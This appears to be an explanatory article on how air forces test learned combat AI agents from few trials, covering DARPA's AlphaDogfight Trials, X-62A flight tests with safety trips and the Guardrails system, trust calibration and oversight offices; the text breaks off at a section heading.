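# How test pilots and defence organisations judge combat AI from a small number of trials

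## Who tests combat aircraft, and what they mean by "it works"

An air force flight-tests a new aircraft or weapon before giving it to its squadrons, first with engineers and specially trained pilots and later with the kind of crews who will use it. The practice developed for machines whose behaviour engineers had designed and could describe in advance. In recent years testers have had to apply it to learned agents, software that flies or fights using behaviour acquired by machine learning instead of hand-written rules. They have few flights in which to test these agents, and the flights cover a narrow range of conditions.

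Most of the public evidence is American. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, started a programme called Air Combat Evolution (ACE). It used dogfights, close-range turning fights between fighters, to study and raise pilots' trust in combat autonomy. ACE's agents later flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, with safety pilots aboard who could disconnect the agent and take control. The Air Force is also buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed, semi-autonomous jets meant to fight alongside crewed fighters.

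### What a learned agent is

A stern conversion is one way for a fighter to get behind its opponent, where it can aim its gun without the opponent being able to aim back. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) shows how a programmer can write this manoeuvre as a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of conditions and actions that the computer works through at every time step. Two branches match the opponent's speed and altitude. A third steers the fighter through a series of subgoals, all of which it must reach before it may turn in behind the opponent. An engineer can follow the branches to find out what the aircraft will do if the opponent starts to climb and, if the response is a bad one, find the rule that produced it.

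A learned agent usually acquires the manoeuvre through reinforcement learning. The designers build a simulator, decide what the agent can observe (the state, *s*) and control (the action, *a*), and write a reward function *R(s, a)* instead of steering rules. The function might give points for every second behind the opponent and take them away for hitting the ground. The agent flies one simulated engagement after another while an algorithm adjusts its policy, the mapping from states to actions, to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. A reward given only for a kill comes too rarely to teach the agent much early on, so designers often add smaller rewards for partial progress.

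Training typically produces a neural network, which turns observations into stick and throttle commands by passing them through layers of weighted sums. Training sets the weights, but an engineer can print every one of them and still not know whether the aircraft will break off the chase at low altitude. As Gorton and colleagues put it, the rationale for the actions is implicit, so somebody has to run the agent to find out what it does.

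In *The AI Test Force*, Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, used driving to explain the difference to Prince. Cruise control follows a rule that an expert coded, but a set of rules for driving through downtown New York would have to cover jaywalkers, stray bicycles and much else. Machine learning can cope with that kind of disorder, but Valpiani said that humans find the algorithms hard to scrutinise, and may ask for the same thing twice and get "two completely different outcomes". This is partly because some of the training methods that Gorton and colleagues describe produce a policy that is a probability distribution over actions, so the agent can act differently in identical circumstances. Other methods fix one action for each state, but two real flights never begin in exactly the same state. A single successful pass behind the opponent is therefore only one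 of the passes the agent could have flown.

Each additional live trial of a stern conversion takes two aircraft, their crews, fuel, reserved airspace and a team of engineers watching the data. A sortie, one flight by one aircraft, has room for a limited number of test points, the planned conditions or manoeuvres that the team wants to see. Putting immature software in charge of a fighter close to another one is also dangerous. Valpiani called the X-62A the only platform in the world on which testers could fly such software, even software that performs poorly, without really endangering aircraft or crew. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes tests without an opponent, which collected some 200 hours of data in three years from a two-seat light aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. The crews flew every test in simulation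 first.

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who reports that the agent "works" may mean only that people can fly with it safely. While trying to get behind its opponent, it does not hit the ground or the other aircraft, does not overstress the airframe, and gives up control when the safety pilot wants it back. An agent could meet this standard without ever getting behind its opponent. The X-62A also has independent automatic checks, called the safety limits, that disconnect the agent when the jet leaves a permitted range of conditions. An uneventful flight is therefore evidence for the limits and the safety pilot as well as for the software.

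A stronger claim is that the agent performs its tactical task under test conditions. It gets behind the opponent the team provided, from the starting positions on the test card, using the information about that opponent that the set-up supplied. This result is measurable, but it is established only for those conditions.

A squadron needs the agent to do the same in combat, where the opponent has not agreed to a starting position, may have a wingman, and may be jamming the sensors that tell the agent where he is. Getting behind him may even be a mistake if it means holding a predictable turn while someone else lines up a missile. Peacetime flights can't show directly how the agent would perform in combat. Anyone who says it will do the same is inferring this from test results and from an argument that the test conditions were close enough to real ones.

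Military testing is usually divided, roughly, into developmental and operational test. In developmental test, engineers and test pilots check whether a system is safe and meets its specification. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering lists among the purposes of developmental test feedback on contractual technical performance and a judgement of whether the system is ready for operational test. In operational test, ordinary users try the system to find out whether it is effective in its mission. The federal statute, as published by govinfo, describes a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine effectiveness and suitability for "typical military users". Suitability includes whether the system is reliable and whether a squadron can maintain it.

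*Realistic Operational Conditions*, from the Pentagon's operational-test office (DOT&E), lists some of what makes a test realistic: typical operators and maintainers, test articles representative of production, adequate representation of the threat, and missions flown end to end. An agent that can get behind its opponent would therefore have to fly a whole mission, in which that manoeuvre, the stern conversion, takes a few seconds out of an hour or two and may never come up. The National Academies' *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* observes that operational testing may be the first and only time anyone sees the complete system in a realistic environment before it enters service. Even so, the test is not real combat, and the people playing the enemy can imitate only what their own side knows about the enemy.

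### The people who give the verdict

Test pilots and flight-test engineers get the aircraft first. In the United States, they train together in a 48-week course at the Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Test Pilot School*, the pilots fly "carefully crafted flight profiles, not daring aerial maneuvers", and learn to hold speed to the nearest knot and height almost to the foot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Test Pilots for Tomorrow* describes how the engineers manage the evaluation from a control station on the ground. To test the agent that gets behind its opponent, such a team will want to fly the same approach repeatedly, change one condition at a time, and find where the agent goes wrong.

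Pilots and engineers can judge the same test differently. In the Canadian tests by Wang and colleagues, the engineers were content when the aeroplane taxied gently, as its designers intended, but the pilot sometimes found it slow and took over. Pilots also accepted larger and faster control movements from themselves than from the software, although they knew the software had finer control. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two pilots and three engineers who reconstructed their own trust afterwards from recordings. But the pattern is believable, because the pilot is inside the aeroplane while the engineer looks at a graph.

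Test teams also work against a schedule, and developmental testers get blamed for testing either too little or too much. Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pacini, who commanded a flight-test squadron at Edwards, told Prince that combat units would bear all the risk if nothing were tested, and would never receive anything if testing never ended.

Combat squadron pilots look for something else, because they will have to fight with the result or beside it. Their experts on tactics come from the Weapons School at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, which takes pilots who are already qualified instructors. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Weapons School* reports that about 150 people graduate every six months and return to their units as weapons officers. The school's staff also write tactical doctrine and check tactics before the rest of the force adopts them. A weapons officer who watches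 the agent manoeuvre behind its opponent is likely to ask whether a competent enemy would have allowed it. This expert judgement is useful, but it does not settle the statutory question about typical users, who are squadron pilots with less experience, flying on an ordinary day.

Independent operational testers exist because the Air Force once left this work to people with a stake in the results. AFOTEC (2022), the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, says that from 1958 to 1973 the major commands tested their own systems and often put quick deployment ahead of thorough testing. A Pentagon study then found severe operational deficiencies in 21 of 22 major weapon systems used in Vietnam between 1965 and 1970. Many in Congress concluded that the commands that developed and used the weapons had become "less impartial" about them, and in 1974 the Air Force opened a test centre independent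 of both. Its teams include people from the commands that will operate the system, but the law restricts contractors' role in dedicated operational tests. AFOTEC shares flights with developmental testers when test articles are costly or few, which saves sorties but makes the two kinds of testing less separate. It reports directly to the Air Force's Chief of Staff, so it is not independent of the service's leadership.

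A second office, outside the services, checks their work. Congress created the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to report to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress itself. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut that took the office from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). Hegseth said much of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. Former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon would lose critical independent oversight (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by GAO, which audits for Congress, counted 14 civilian posts for air warfare before the order, 4 just after it and 6 in January 2026. The number of programmes the office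 oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, which GAO attributes to several causes. GAO concluded that the reductions constrain the depth and breadth of oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Former officials who spoke to Defense One thought the cut might weaken second opinions without affecting safety. That is plausible, since developmental testers are mainly responsible for flight safety. The loss would then fall on the testing of performance in combat, where the evidence is already weakest.

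The last group consists of the officials who approve production and use: programme managers, senior commanders and political appointees. They rarely see individual test points and rely on summaries. They work under rules such as the one described in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, which keeps major programmes in low-rate production until initial operational testing is complete. A delay reflects badly on them straight away, while a hidden fault may surface years later, in somebody else's tenure, so their public statements tend to emphasise speed. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reported that in October 2026, after an F-22 pilot had directed one of the new uncrewed jets in flight, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink praised "delivering capability to the warfighter at unprecedented speed", though he also mentioned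 disciplined assessment.

That flight is a good example of this ambiguity. The pilot gave high-level directives, and the software aboard the other aircraft, a YFQ-44A, turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Developmental, operational and experimental units all took part. But the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the software (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). An outsider can conclude that the two aircraft flew together and that the link between them worked, but cannot tell whether the uncrewed jet did its tactical task well, or by what standard.

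### Trust and trustworthiness

Pilots and officials seldom wait for proof, which they could not get anyway. They act on trust, which Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. A pilot may trust the agent but fly the stern conversion by hand because he has no time to engage it, or distrust the agent but let it fly because he is busy with other tasks.

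Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how well it performs in a given situation, so a single score can't describe it for every situation. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) gives the example of a highly lethal attack drone, which a regular unit at war with a comparable enemy may find very trustworthy and a peacekeeping force may find not trustworthy at all. Similarly, an agent may deserve trust to get behind a single opponent but no trust when it faces two.

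Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy a system is. Overtrust is trust above that level, and it leads to misuse. Lee and See cite pilots who failed to intervene while the autopilot flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. Distrust is trust below that level, and it leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also describe two ways trust can be too coarse. It has poor resolution if it hardly changes when the system becomes much better or worse, and poor specificity if someone trusts "the AI" as a whole without distinguishing its functions.

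A pilot's trust can also match a system's trustworthiness by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports a stricter condition from research on automation, that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. A pilot who trusts the agent after one spectacular pass, and happens to be right, would not meet this condition. This is a realistic possibility when pilots have so few sorties to judge from.

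In its original announcement of ACE, quoted in Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen*, DARPA promised methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" human trust in combat autonomy. Calibrating trust and increasing it conflict if pilots start out trusting the agent too much, because calibration then means lowering their trust.

### Chronology

- 2019: DARPA announces Air Combat Evolution.
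- 2020: the AlphaDogfight Trials take place in simulation.
- 2022–2023: learned agents fly the X-62A.
- 2025: Saab and Helsing fly the Centaur agent in a Gripen E; the YFQ-42A makes its first flight in August and the YFQ-44A, as Losey (2025), in *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*, reported, in October.
- 2026: CCA production contracts in June; live-fire tests in July, which Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, dates, and in November; the F-22 control flight in October; and the Emerald Flag exercise, which Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) lists for December.

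## The AlphaDogfight Trials: what a 5-0 win in a simulator was taken to show

On 20 August 2020 a learned agent, Falco, fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator and won all five dogfights. The match closed the AlphaDogfight Trials, a year-long contest that DARPA ran as a preliminary to ACE. DARPA wanted to know whether software could learn close-range air combat at all, and it hoped to attract developers who did not usually work for the military. ACE's agents did not fly a real aircraft until December 2022, when they controlled the X-62A over several days of flights (DARPA, 2023).

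DARPA expected dogfights to be rare in future wars, but its *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) gives other reasons for choosing them. A dogfight has a clear objective and a measurable outcome. New fighter pilots also learn to dogfight early, because it lets their instructors judge them and come to trust them. In slides published by NDIA, a defence-industry association, Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed ACE, proposed using "existing methods designed for humans" to mature the software and build trust in it. But an instructor who watches a young pilot win can assume a good deal that the fight did not test, such as that the pilot understands orders and will be able to learn the next skill. Nobody could assume this of an agent that had learned only to dogfight.

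### Eight teams and one simulator

The eight teams included a university institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin, and competed without prize money, according to DARPA (2019). The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator, supplied practice opponents and ran the events. Its staff later published the scores in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022).

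The simulator used JSBSim, an open-source model of how an aircraft moves, to fly two F-16s. Lockheed's developers describe the rules in detail in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023). An agent could adjust the control surfaces and the throttle fifty times per simulated second. It received exact values for the position, attitude, speed and damage of both aircraft.

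There were no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone, two degrees wide, that extended from 500 to 3,000 feet in front of its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

*D(d)* = (3000 − *d*) / 2500,

so it was greatest at 500 feet, half as great at 1,750 feet, and zero at 3,000. Even at its far end the cone was only about 105 feet across. A fight ended when one aircraft had lost all its health or had dropped below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that stood for the ground. After five minutes it was a draw.

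APL gave the teams opponents of increasing difficulty. Zombie flew straight and level, like a cruise missile. Rosie made small changes of height and speed on a timer. BUD FSM recognised the state of the fight and gave a scripted response. Such an agent might brake sharply to make an opponent closing in from behind shoot past. The hardest opponent was AlphaMav0, a machine-learning agent that APL meant to stand for an expert pilot.

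AlphaMav0 learned by self-play, fighting earlier versions of itself. APL's software kept a library of frozen copies and matched the newest version against them, choosing strong opponents more often than weak ones. Once the newest version won a large enough share of its fights, the software added a frozen copy of it to the library and continued training. The software compared versions by Elo rating, which is used in chess to estimate players' relative strength from their results. Varied opponents were important because an agent that fights only one can learn to exploit that opponent's habits and be helpless against any other.

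The teams' software flew against APL's agents in November 2019 and January 2020. At the first trial it struggled simply to fly the aircraft, but by the second, Javorsek said, pilots thought its flying "looked a lot like basic fighter maneuvers" (Aviation Week's *DARPA*). DARPA had planned to hold the third event near Las Vegas in March 2020, where Air Force fighter pilots would watch and criticise the human's fight. The pandemic delayed it until August and turned it into a public video broadcast. APL added a practice tournament in May.

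The August event lasted three days. The teams fought APL's agents on the first day and each other on the second, and the best four advanced to a knockout round on the third. DeMay and colleagues report that Lockheed beat PhysicsAI 13-2 over 20 engagements, and that Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17-2. The engagements missing from these scores were presumably draws. Heron won the final 16-4.

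The ranking might have been different on another date. Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that his team was well ahead in April and that its main rivals then caught up while Heron was stuck. He did not know whether Heron would have won in June or July.

### How the finalists learned to fight

Heron gave Falco a simple reward, based mainly on how directly its nose pointed at the opponent and how far away the opponent was. When their first algorithm stopped producing improvement, the developers switched to proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy changes at each update. Falco trained against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, control methods and network designs.

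Aviation Week wrote that this training took billions of dogfights, which can't be right. Darcey told Overt Defense that the four billion "steps" Heron had mentioned were units of time, perhaps a tenth of a second each, and added up to 31 years of flying. That is slightly less than a billion seconds, so a billion dogfights would have lasted less than a second each. Darcey's figures are rough too, since four billion tenths of a second make about 13 years. On either figure, Falco had practised for at least 50 times as long as its human opponent, who had a little over 2,000 hours in the F-16.

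Nobody at Heron told Falco to attack head-on. Darcey thought the agents in the league had become so good at ordinary manoeuvring that they could rarely get behind each other, and many fights ended in draws. Agents that shot at the opponent as they approached, before the turning fight began, won more often, and Heron selected the winning agents.

Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, consisted of three policies that could each fly a whole fight and a fourth that chose between them ten times a second. The first tried to reach the control zone, a region behind the opponent where the opponent cannot shake off the attacker. The second attacked from any side and favoured close shots that did the most damage, even at the risk of a counter-attack. The third also attacked from any side, but prioritised staying in a position to score over how much each shot scored. Pilots helped design the rewards used in training.

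Pope and colleagues later looked into why PHANG-MAN had lost the final. It scored 7 per cent more shots than Falco, but from further away, where they did less damage. Inside 800 feet it tended to stop attacking and manoeuvre for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking. They suspected this came from their training method, which multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to give the agent more practice at shooting, so there was usually a next pass. In the final, PHANG-MAN mostly did not survive the first pass, though when it did, it generally got into the better position. This is the losing side's account, but if it is right, the 16-4 score mainly measured who won the first head-on pass under this damage rule, and is much weaker evidence about the turning fight that pilots think of as dogfighting.

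Lockheed's team also found that the same agent could win a fight on one type of graphics processor and lose it on another. Given the same inputs, the network's outputs could differ by about a millionth between processors, and these differences accumulated 50 times a second. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, and dealt with the problem by cutting off the later decimals.

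### Five fights against a pilot

DARPA identified Heron's human opponent, a graduate of the Weapons School's instructor course, only by his call sign, Banger. He flew with a virtual-reality headset and replica controls, and the display was intended to give him the same information as the agent. An icon pointed towards Falco when it was out of view. The five fights started at various altitudes, with neither side at an advantage, and together took about ten minutes.

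Falco won mostly at the merge, when the two fighters first met. It turned hard to point its nose at Banger's aircraft and kept him in its cone as they approached each other. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each would cross the range in which damage counted, 3,000 to 500 feet, in less than two seconds, so a small difference in aim could decide the fight. Ben Bell, who led Falco's development, attributed its aim to smooth control. Falco changed its commands only about ten times a second, so it had to plan its path about three seconds ahead.

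Pilots may not attack like this in peacetime practice. They must follow the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), and Aviation Week describes two limits in the training rules that prevent collisions. Pilots must not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gun shots at angles above 135 degrees, measured from the opponent's tail, so that a head-on shot is at 180 degrees. Javorsek said both sides were "violating routinely" in the simulator. But Banger thought that the rules had given him habits, and that Falco exploited his reluctance to fly close to another aircraft. The damage formula added to his disadvantage because it rewarded shots most at 500 feet, the minimum passing distance in the training rules.

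The result was still fair, because an enemy in wartime would not follow the training rules either. But pilots also avoid head-on gun attacks because the opponent can shoot back. According to Pope and colleagues, Falco often finished its fights against PHANG-MAN with little health left, and these counted as full wins. A commander might accept such wins from a cheap uncrewed jet. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot for him, though he would presumably be less willing to take it with himself on board.

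In the fifth fight Banger changed his tactics. He survived the first passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight, as DeMay and colleagues describe, and then took Falco down towards the hard deck. This was shrewd because, according to Bell, Heron's agents had flown into the hard deck almost half the time when on the defensive in earlier trials. Heron had concentrated on this fault before the final, and Falco stayed above 1,000 feet and won.

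Under the rules, only Banger could learn during the match. He might have found a way to counter Falco in ten more fights, and five results give only a rough estimate of how often Falco would have beaten him, let alone other pilots. Every fight began from a neutral position, so Falco never had to start with Banger behind it, the position in which Heron's earlier agents had been weakest.

PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the F-16 instructor course 5-0, according to Pope and colleagues, who include its developers and Javorsek. This makes it less likely that Falco's win was a fluke. But PHANG-MAN had just lost 16-4, and it still won every round against a human expert, partly by taking aggressive shots from head-on and from the side. Either both agents were better dogfighters than the humans, or the simulator suited software so well that any competent agent would have won. The scores don't show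 which explanation is right, because both agents had the same advantages.

### What the simulator left out

When Overt Defense asked Darcey about misconceptions, he said critics were "absolutely" right that the agent had a great advantage over the human, and that Heron had known the agent would have perfect information. He thought this was irrelevant to the aim, which was to show that people should take the technology seriously.

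Perfect information was probably the most important of the simplifications, because the attack Falco used most depended on it. A real fighter's sensors give estimates, with errors and delays, and can lose the target. With a cone two degrees wide, an aiming error of just over one degree is enough to miss. Heron planned to try the agent next in small drones, but at first would still supply the opponent's position artificially.

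The agents also fought only with guns, while modern fighters carry missiles and can shoot from much further away. The agents did not have to decide when to fire. Bell said there would have been too few examples of trigger-pulling to learn from easily.

Each fight was one-on-one, and Falco could not take instructions from a human. Darcey expected it to do badly with a human wingman. It might rely on the wingman to make the same head-on passes, which "a human's not going to do", and would not respond well when the wingman didn't make them.

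Banger flew in a virtual-reality cockpit, so he did not feel the physical strain of hard turns, which can exhaust a pilot or make him black out. If anything, this helped him. But he also had to fight an unfamiliar kind of battle through a headset, without the sensations pilots use to judge what their aircraft is doing.

### Respect and "AI theater"

DARPA's stated goal, as Javorsek put it afterwards, was "to earn the respect of a fighter pilot", and through him that of other fighter pilots (DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020)), not to find out how well an agent would do in war. When DARPA announced the teams in 2019, he had explained the human match by saying that "warfighters trust things that work". However, the contest could only show them something that worked in a simulator.

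Banger's verdict was more careful than many of the headlines. He told Aviation Week that it would show "a lack of integrity" to say he did not trust Falco's fine control and its ability to score kills. That trust covered particular functions he had just experienced five times. He did not say he would trust Falco to choose targets or to fly next to him.

Before Banger's loss, another weapons-school graduate had lost to a program called ALPHA in an Air Force simulator, as Pope and colleagues mention. Nicholas Ernest and colleagues published their paper on ALPHA in 2016. It used genetic fuzzy trees, which are sets of if-then rules with graded conditions that an evolutionary search adjusts. The pilot, retired Colonel Gene Lee, co-authored the paper, so he had a stake in the work he endorsed.

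Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, called the DARPA match "totally AI theater" in FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight*. She suspected DARPA had chosen dogfighting because it was cool and relatively easy to program. Ian McCulloh, chief data scientist at Accenture Federal Services, called this an "oversimplification". He thought another example of a machine outperforming a human would encourage useful research, although it did not prove that algorithms were ready to replace pilots.

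The two views were closer than these phrases suggest. Cummings thought this kind of developmental work was critical and wanted DARPA to set much harder tasks. DARPA's people had said in advance that dogfighting suited machine learning. During the broadcast, the commentator Justin Mock said that the trials were not "definitive", but that "in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works" (Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*). The evidence supports that claim. In less than a year, several teams had gone from agents that could barely fly to agents that beat an expert at a demanding task, which proved wrong anyone who had thought this impossible.

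Cummings was right about the staging, though. DeMay and colleagues write that they modelled the event on e-sports, with a studio, expert commentary and a programme inspired partly by ESPN's *SportsCenter*. The broadcast had over 440,000 views on YouTube by the time they published. They also conclude that the trials showed agents could "surpass the performance of human experts", and mention the unrealistic conditions only later. Most viewers will have remembered the 5-0 score but not the cone, the perfect information or the hard deck. A memorable show was a sensible way to win pilots' respect, if that was the purpose, but it did little to help them decide how much respect was warranted.

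Javorsek told Aviation Today (2020) that older pilots tended to trust automation too little, even life-saving systems such as the one that pulls a jet up before it hits the ground, and that there was "a pretty high risk" that younger pilots would trust it too much. A spectacular win might correct the older pilots' distrust but worsen the younger pilots' overtrust. Yet he told Aviation Week that he would consider the trials a success if they convinced "even a couple of pilots" that the agent was making intelligent decisions. By that standard, a pilot who came away trusting Falco too much would also have counted as a success.

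## Test flights of learned agents in real fighters

The AlphaDogfight teams could let their agents crash repeatedly because the F-16s were simulated. The X-62A is a real aircraft that carries people, and the Air Force has only one. Before the Test Pilot School could test how learned agents fly it, the school needed a way to let them control the aircraft without relying on them to keep it safe.

The aircraft was well suited to this. It has flown since the 1990s, and Valpiani told Prince that it can imitate the handling of anything from a C-17 transport to a Cessna. Its crews had therefore already flown with experimental control software and had a proven way to switch it off. Engineers then added the computing power that learned agents need. ASDNews' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air* (2023) lists a new mission computer, nicknamed the "Einstein Box", and tablet displays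 in both cockpits.

### From a command to a control surface

When an agent flies the X-62A in a dogfight, a module called the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS) gives it the state of its own aircraft, such as speed and attitude, and the agent outputs a few numbers as commands. In a simulation of the X-62A described in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network commanded a throttle setting, a roll rate and a load factor. The load factor is the aircraft's lift divided by its weight, which the crew feel as g.

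Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe what happened to such commands in a series of flights in 2024. SACS converted the load factor into a pitch rate, the speed at which the nose should rise. For an aircraft with its wings level, their model relates the two by

*pitch rate* = (*g* / *V*)(*N* − cos *θ*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *V* the airspeed, *N* the load factor and *θ* the angle of the nose above the horizon. In level flight at 250 metres per second, a command for 4 g works out at about 7 degrees per second. Lower layers of the control system then determined how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder. Roll-rate commands went to these layers without conversion. The ACE agents may have used a different set of commands, but they flew on an aircraft with the same SACS module.

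### From a breach to recovery

While the agent flies, a separate system monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. If the agent pulls too hard and the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the agent, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and one of ACE's safety pilots, said that the crew "almost take a breath" then, because the situation seems to keep getting worse before it slowly improves. A safety pilot who dislikes what he sees can also disconnect the agent before it reaches any limit. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* reported that the X-62A had two pilots aboard during the dogfights of September 2023.

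The trip system only has to measure what the aircraft is doing, so it can work without predicting what the agent will do or explaining why the agent pulled too hard. Engineers had proved in the late 1990s that it could take these measurements, and they left it unchanged when they upgraded the rest of the aircraft. Gray called the agents "completely unproven robots", but said that every one of their flight tests had counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16.

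Such limits protect only against the dangers engineers listed, and a second aircraft nearby adds more. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a proposed flight in which a neural network would keep formation with a lead aircraft. Many of its precautions don't involve software. A human pilot flies the aircraft to and from the test range, the team plans every scenario in advance and runs it in simulation first, and the test design leaves enough space for a safety pilot in either aircraft to recover. The analysis covers a proof-of-concept flight, and its developers say an operational system would need much more.

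### Flight rules as constraints

A safety trip protects the crew but also ends the manoeuvre, so a team whose agent keeps causing trips will learn little about its tactics. The ACE developers therefore trained and tested their agents for compliance with flight limits, collision avoidance and the rules of combat training, according to a Defense Department update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. The rules also covered weapons, including the need for a clear line of fire. The department said the team did this "in advance of formal verification methods". In other words, nobody could prove mathematically that the agents would always comply, so the team had to rely on testing.

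Engineers can also enforce rules with a program outside the agent. Singletary and colleagues did this on the X-62A with Guardrails, which gradually changes a dangerous command instead of disconnecting whoever gave it. Each rule becomes a function *h* that is positive while the aircraft complies. For a minimum altitude, *h* is the aircraft's altitude minus the minimum. If several rules apply, Guardrails uses the smallest *h*.

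An aircraft in a steep dive can still be above the minimum altitude when it is already too late to pull out. Guardrails therefore keeps calculating what would happen if the aircraft started a backup manoeuvre immediately, in this case a level 180-degree turn. Roughly speaking, it takes the smallest margin anywhere along that predicted path, *h*ᵢ, and mixes the two commands:

*command* = (1 − λ) × *pilot's command* + λ × *backup command*, where λ = e^(−β max(0, *h*ᵢ)).

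λ is close to 0 far from any limit, so the pilot flies normally, and it rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. The designers choose β, which sets how early the program starts to intervene. As an invented example, suppose the pilot commands a roll towards a forbidden area at 60 degrees per second while the backup command is 20 degrees per second the other way. When λ reaches 0.75, the weighted commands cancel out and the aircraft stops rolling.

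The Test Pilot School flew Guardrails five times between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot took the agent's place and tried to break the limits. He could not fly below 18,700 feet, above 22,700 feet or outside the permitted airspace. He did exceed the 4 g load limit by a fraction of a g, because Guardrails capped the commanded load but the aircraft overshot the command. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and Guardrails.

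Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, which is fair if a small overshoot is acceptable. Singletary runs a company that develops such safety systems. A pilot trying to defeat the program tests it well because he can look for weak spots. But no learned agent flew in these tests, and one might find a combination of commands that no pilot would think of.

### Building up to a dogfight

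Flight testers begin with conditions they are confident about and increase the risk in steps. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that they also try to change one thing at a time, so that they know where to look when something goes wrong. ACE had planned to fly its agents in small aircraft after the simulator and before the F-16. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the X-62A allowed it to skip that step and save a year or more.

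The first flights used simulated opponents. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022, which ACE shared with the laboratory's own programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO). ACE's agents dogfought and AACO's agents fought beyond visual range. An agent that misjudged the distance to its opponent could lose the fight but could not collide with it, though it still had to stay within real airspace boundaries.

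Four developers flew agents for ACE that December: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory that had run the AlphaDogfight Trials. Heron Systems, which built Falco, was not listed under that name. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then managed ACE, said that each sortie included numerous test points, with different starting conditions and simulated opponents. The team had no major problems, but the agents' results differed in some ways from those in simulation. Hefron did not say how, although those details would have been especially useful for judging how well a win in simulation predicts performance in a real aircraft.

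In September 2023 the team added a human opponent in a real F-16. Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, then the school's deputy commandant, said they flew defensive set-ups first, then offensive ones, then nose-to-nose passes. Defensive set-ups, in which the agent tries to escape from an attacker, are presumably the safest place to start, because the human pilot behind the agent can watch both aircraft and keep a safe distance. When the agent attacks, its software controls much of how quickly the two aircraft close. In a nose-to-nose pass the aircraft fly towards each other, which leaves little time to correct a mistake.

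Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reported for the Air Force that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. This distance was still cautious compared with the simulator, where Falco could score from as close as 500 feet, and it ruled out the close head-on attacks that had beaten Banger.

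### New software between flights

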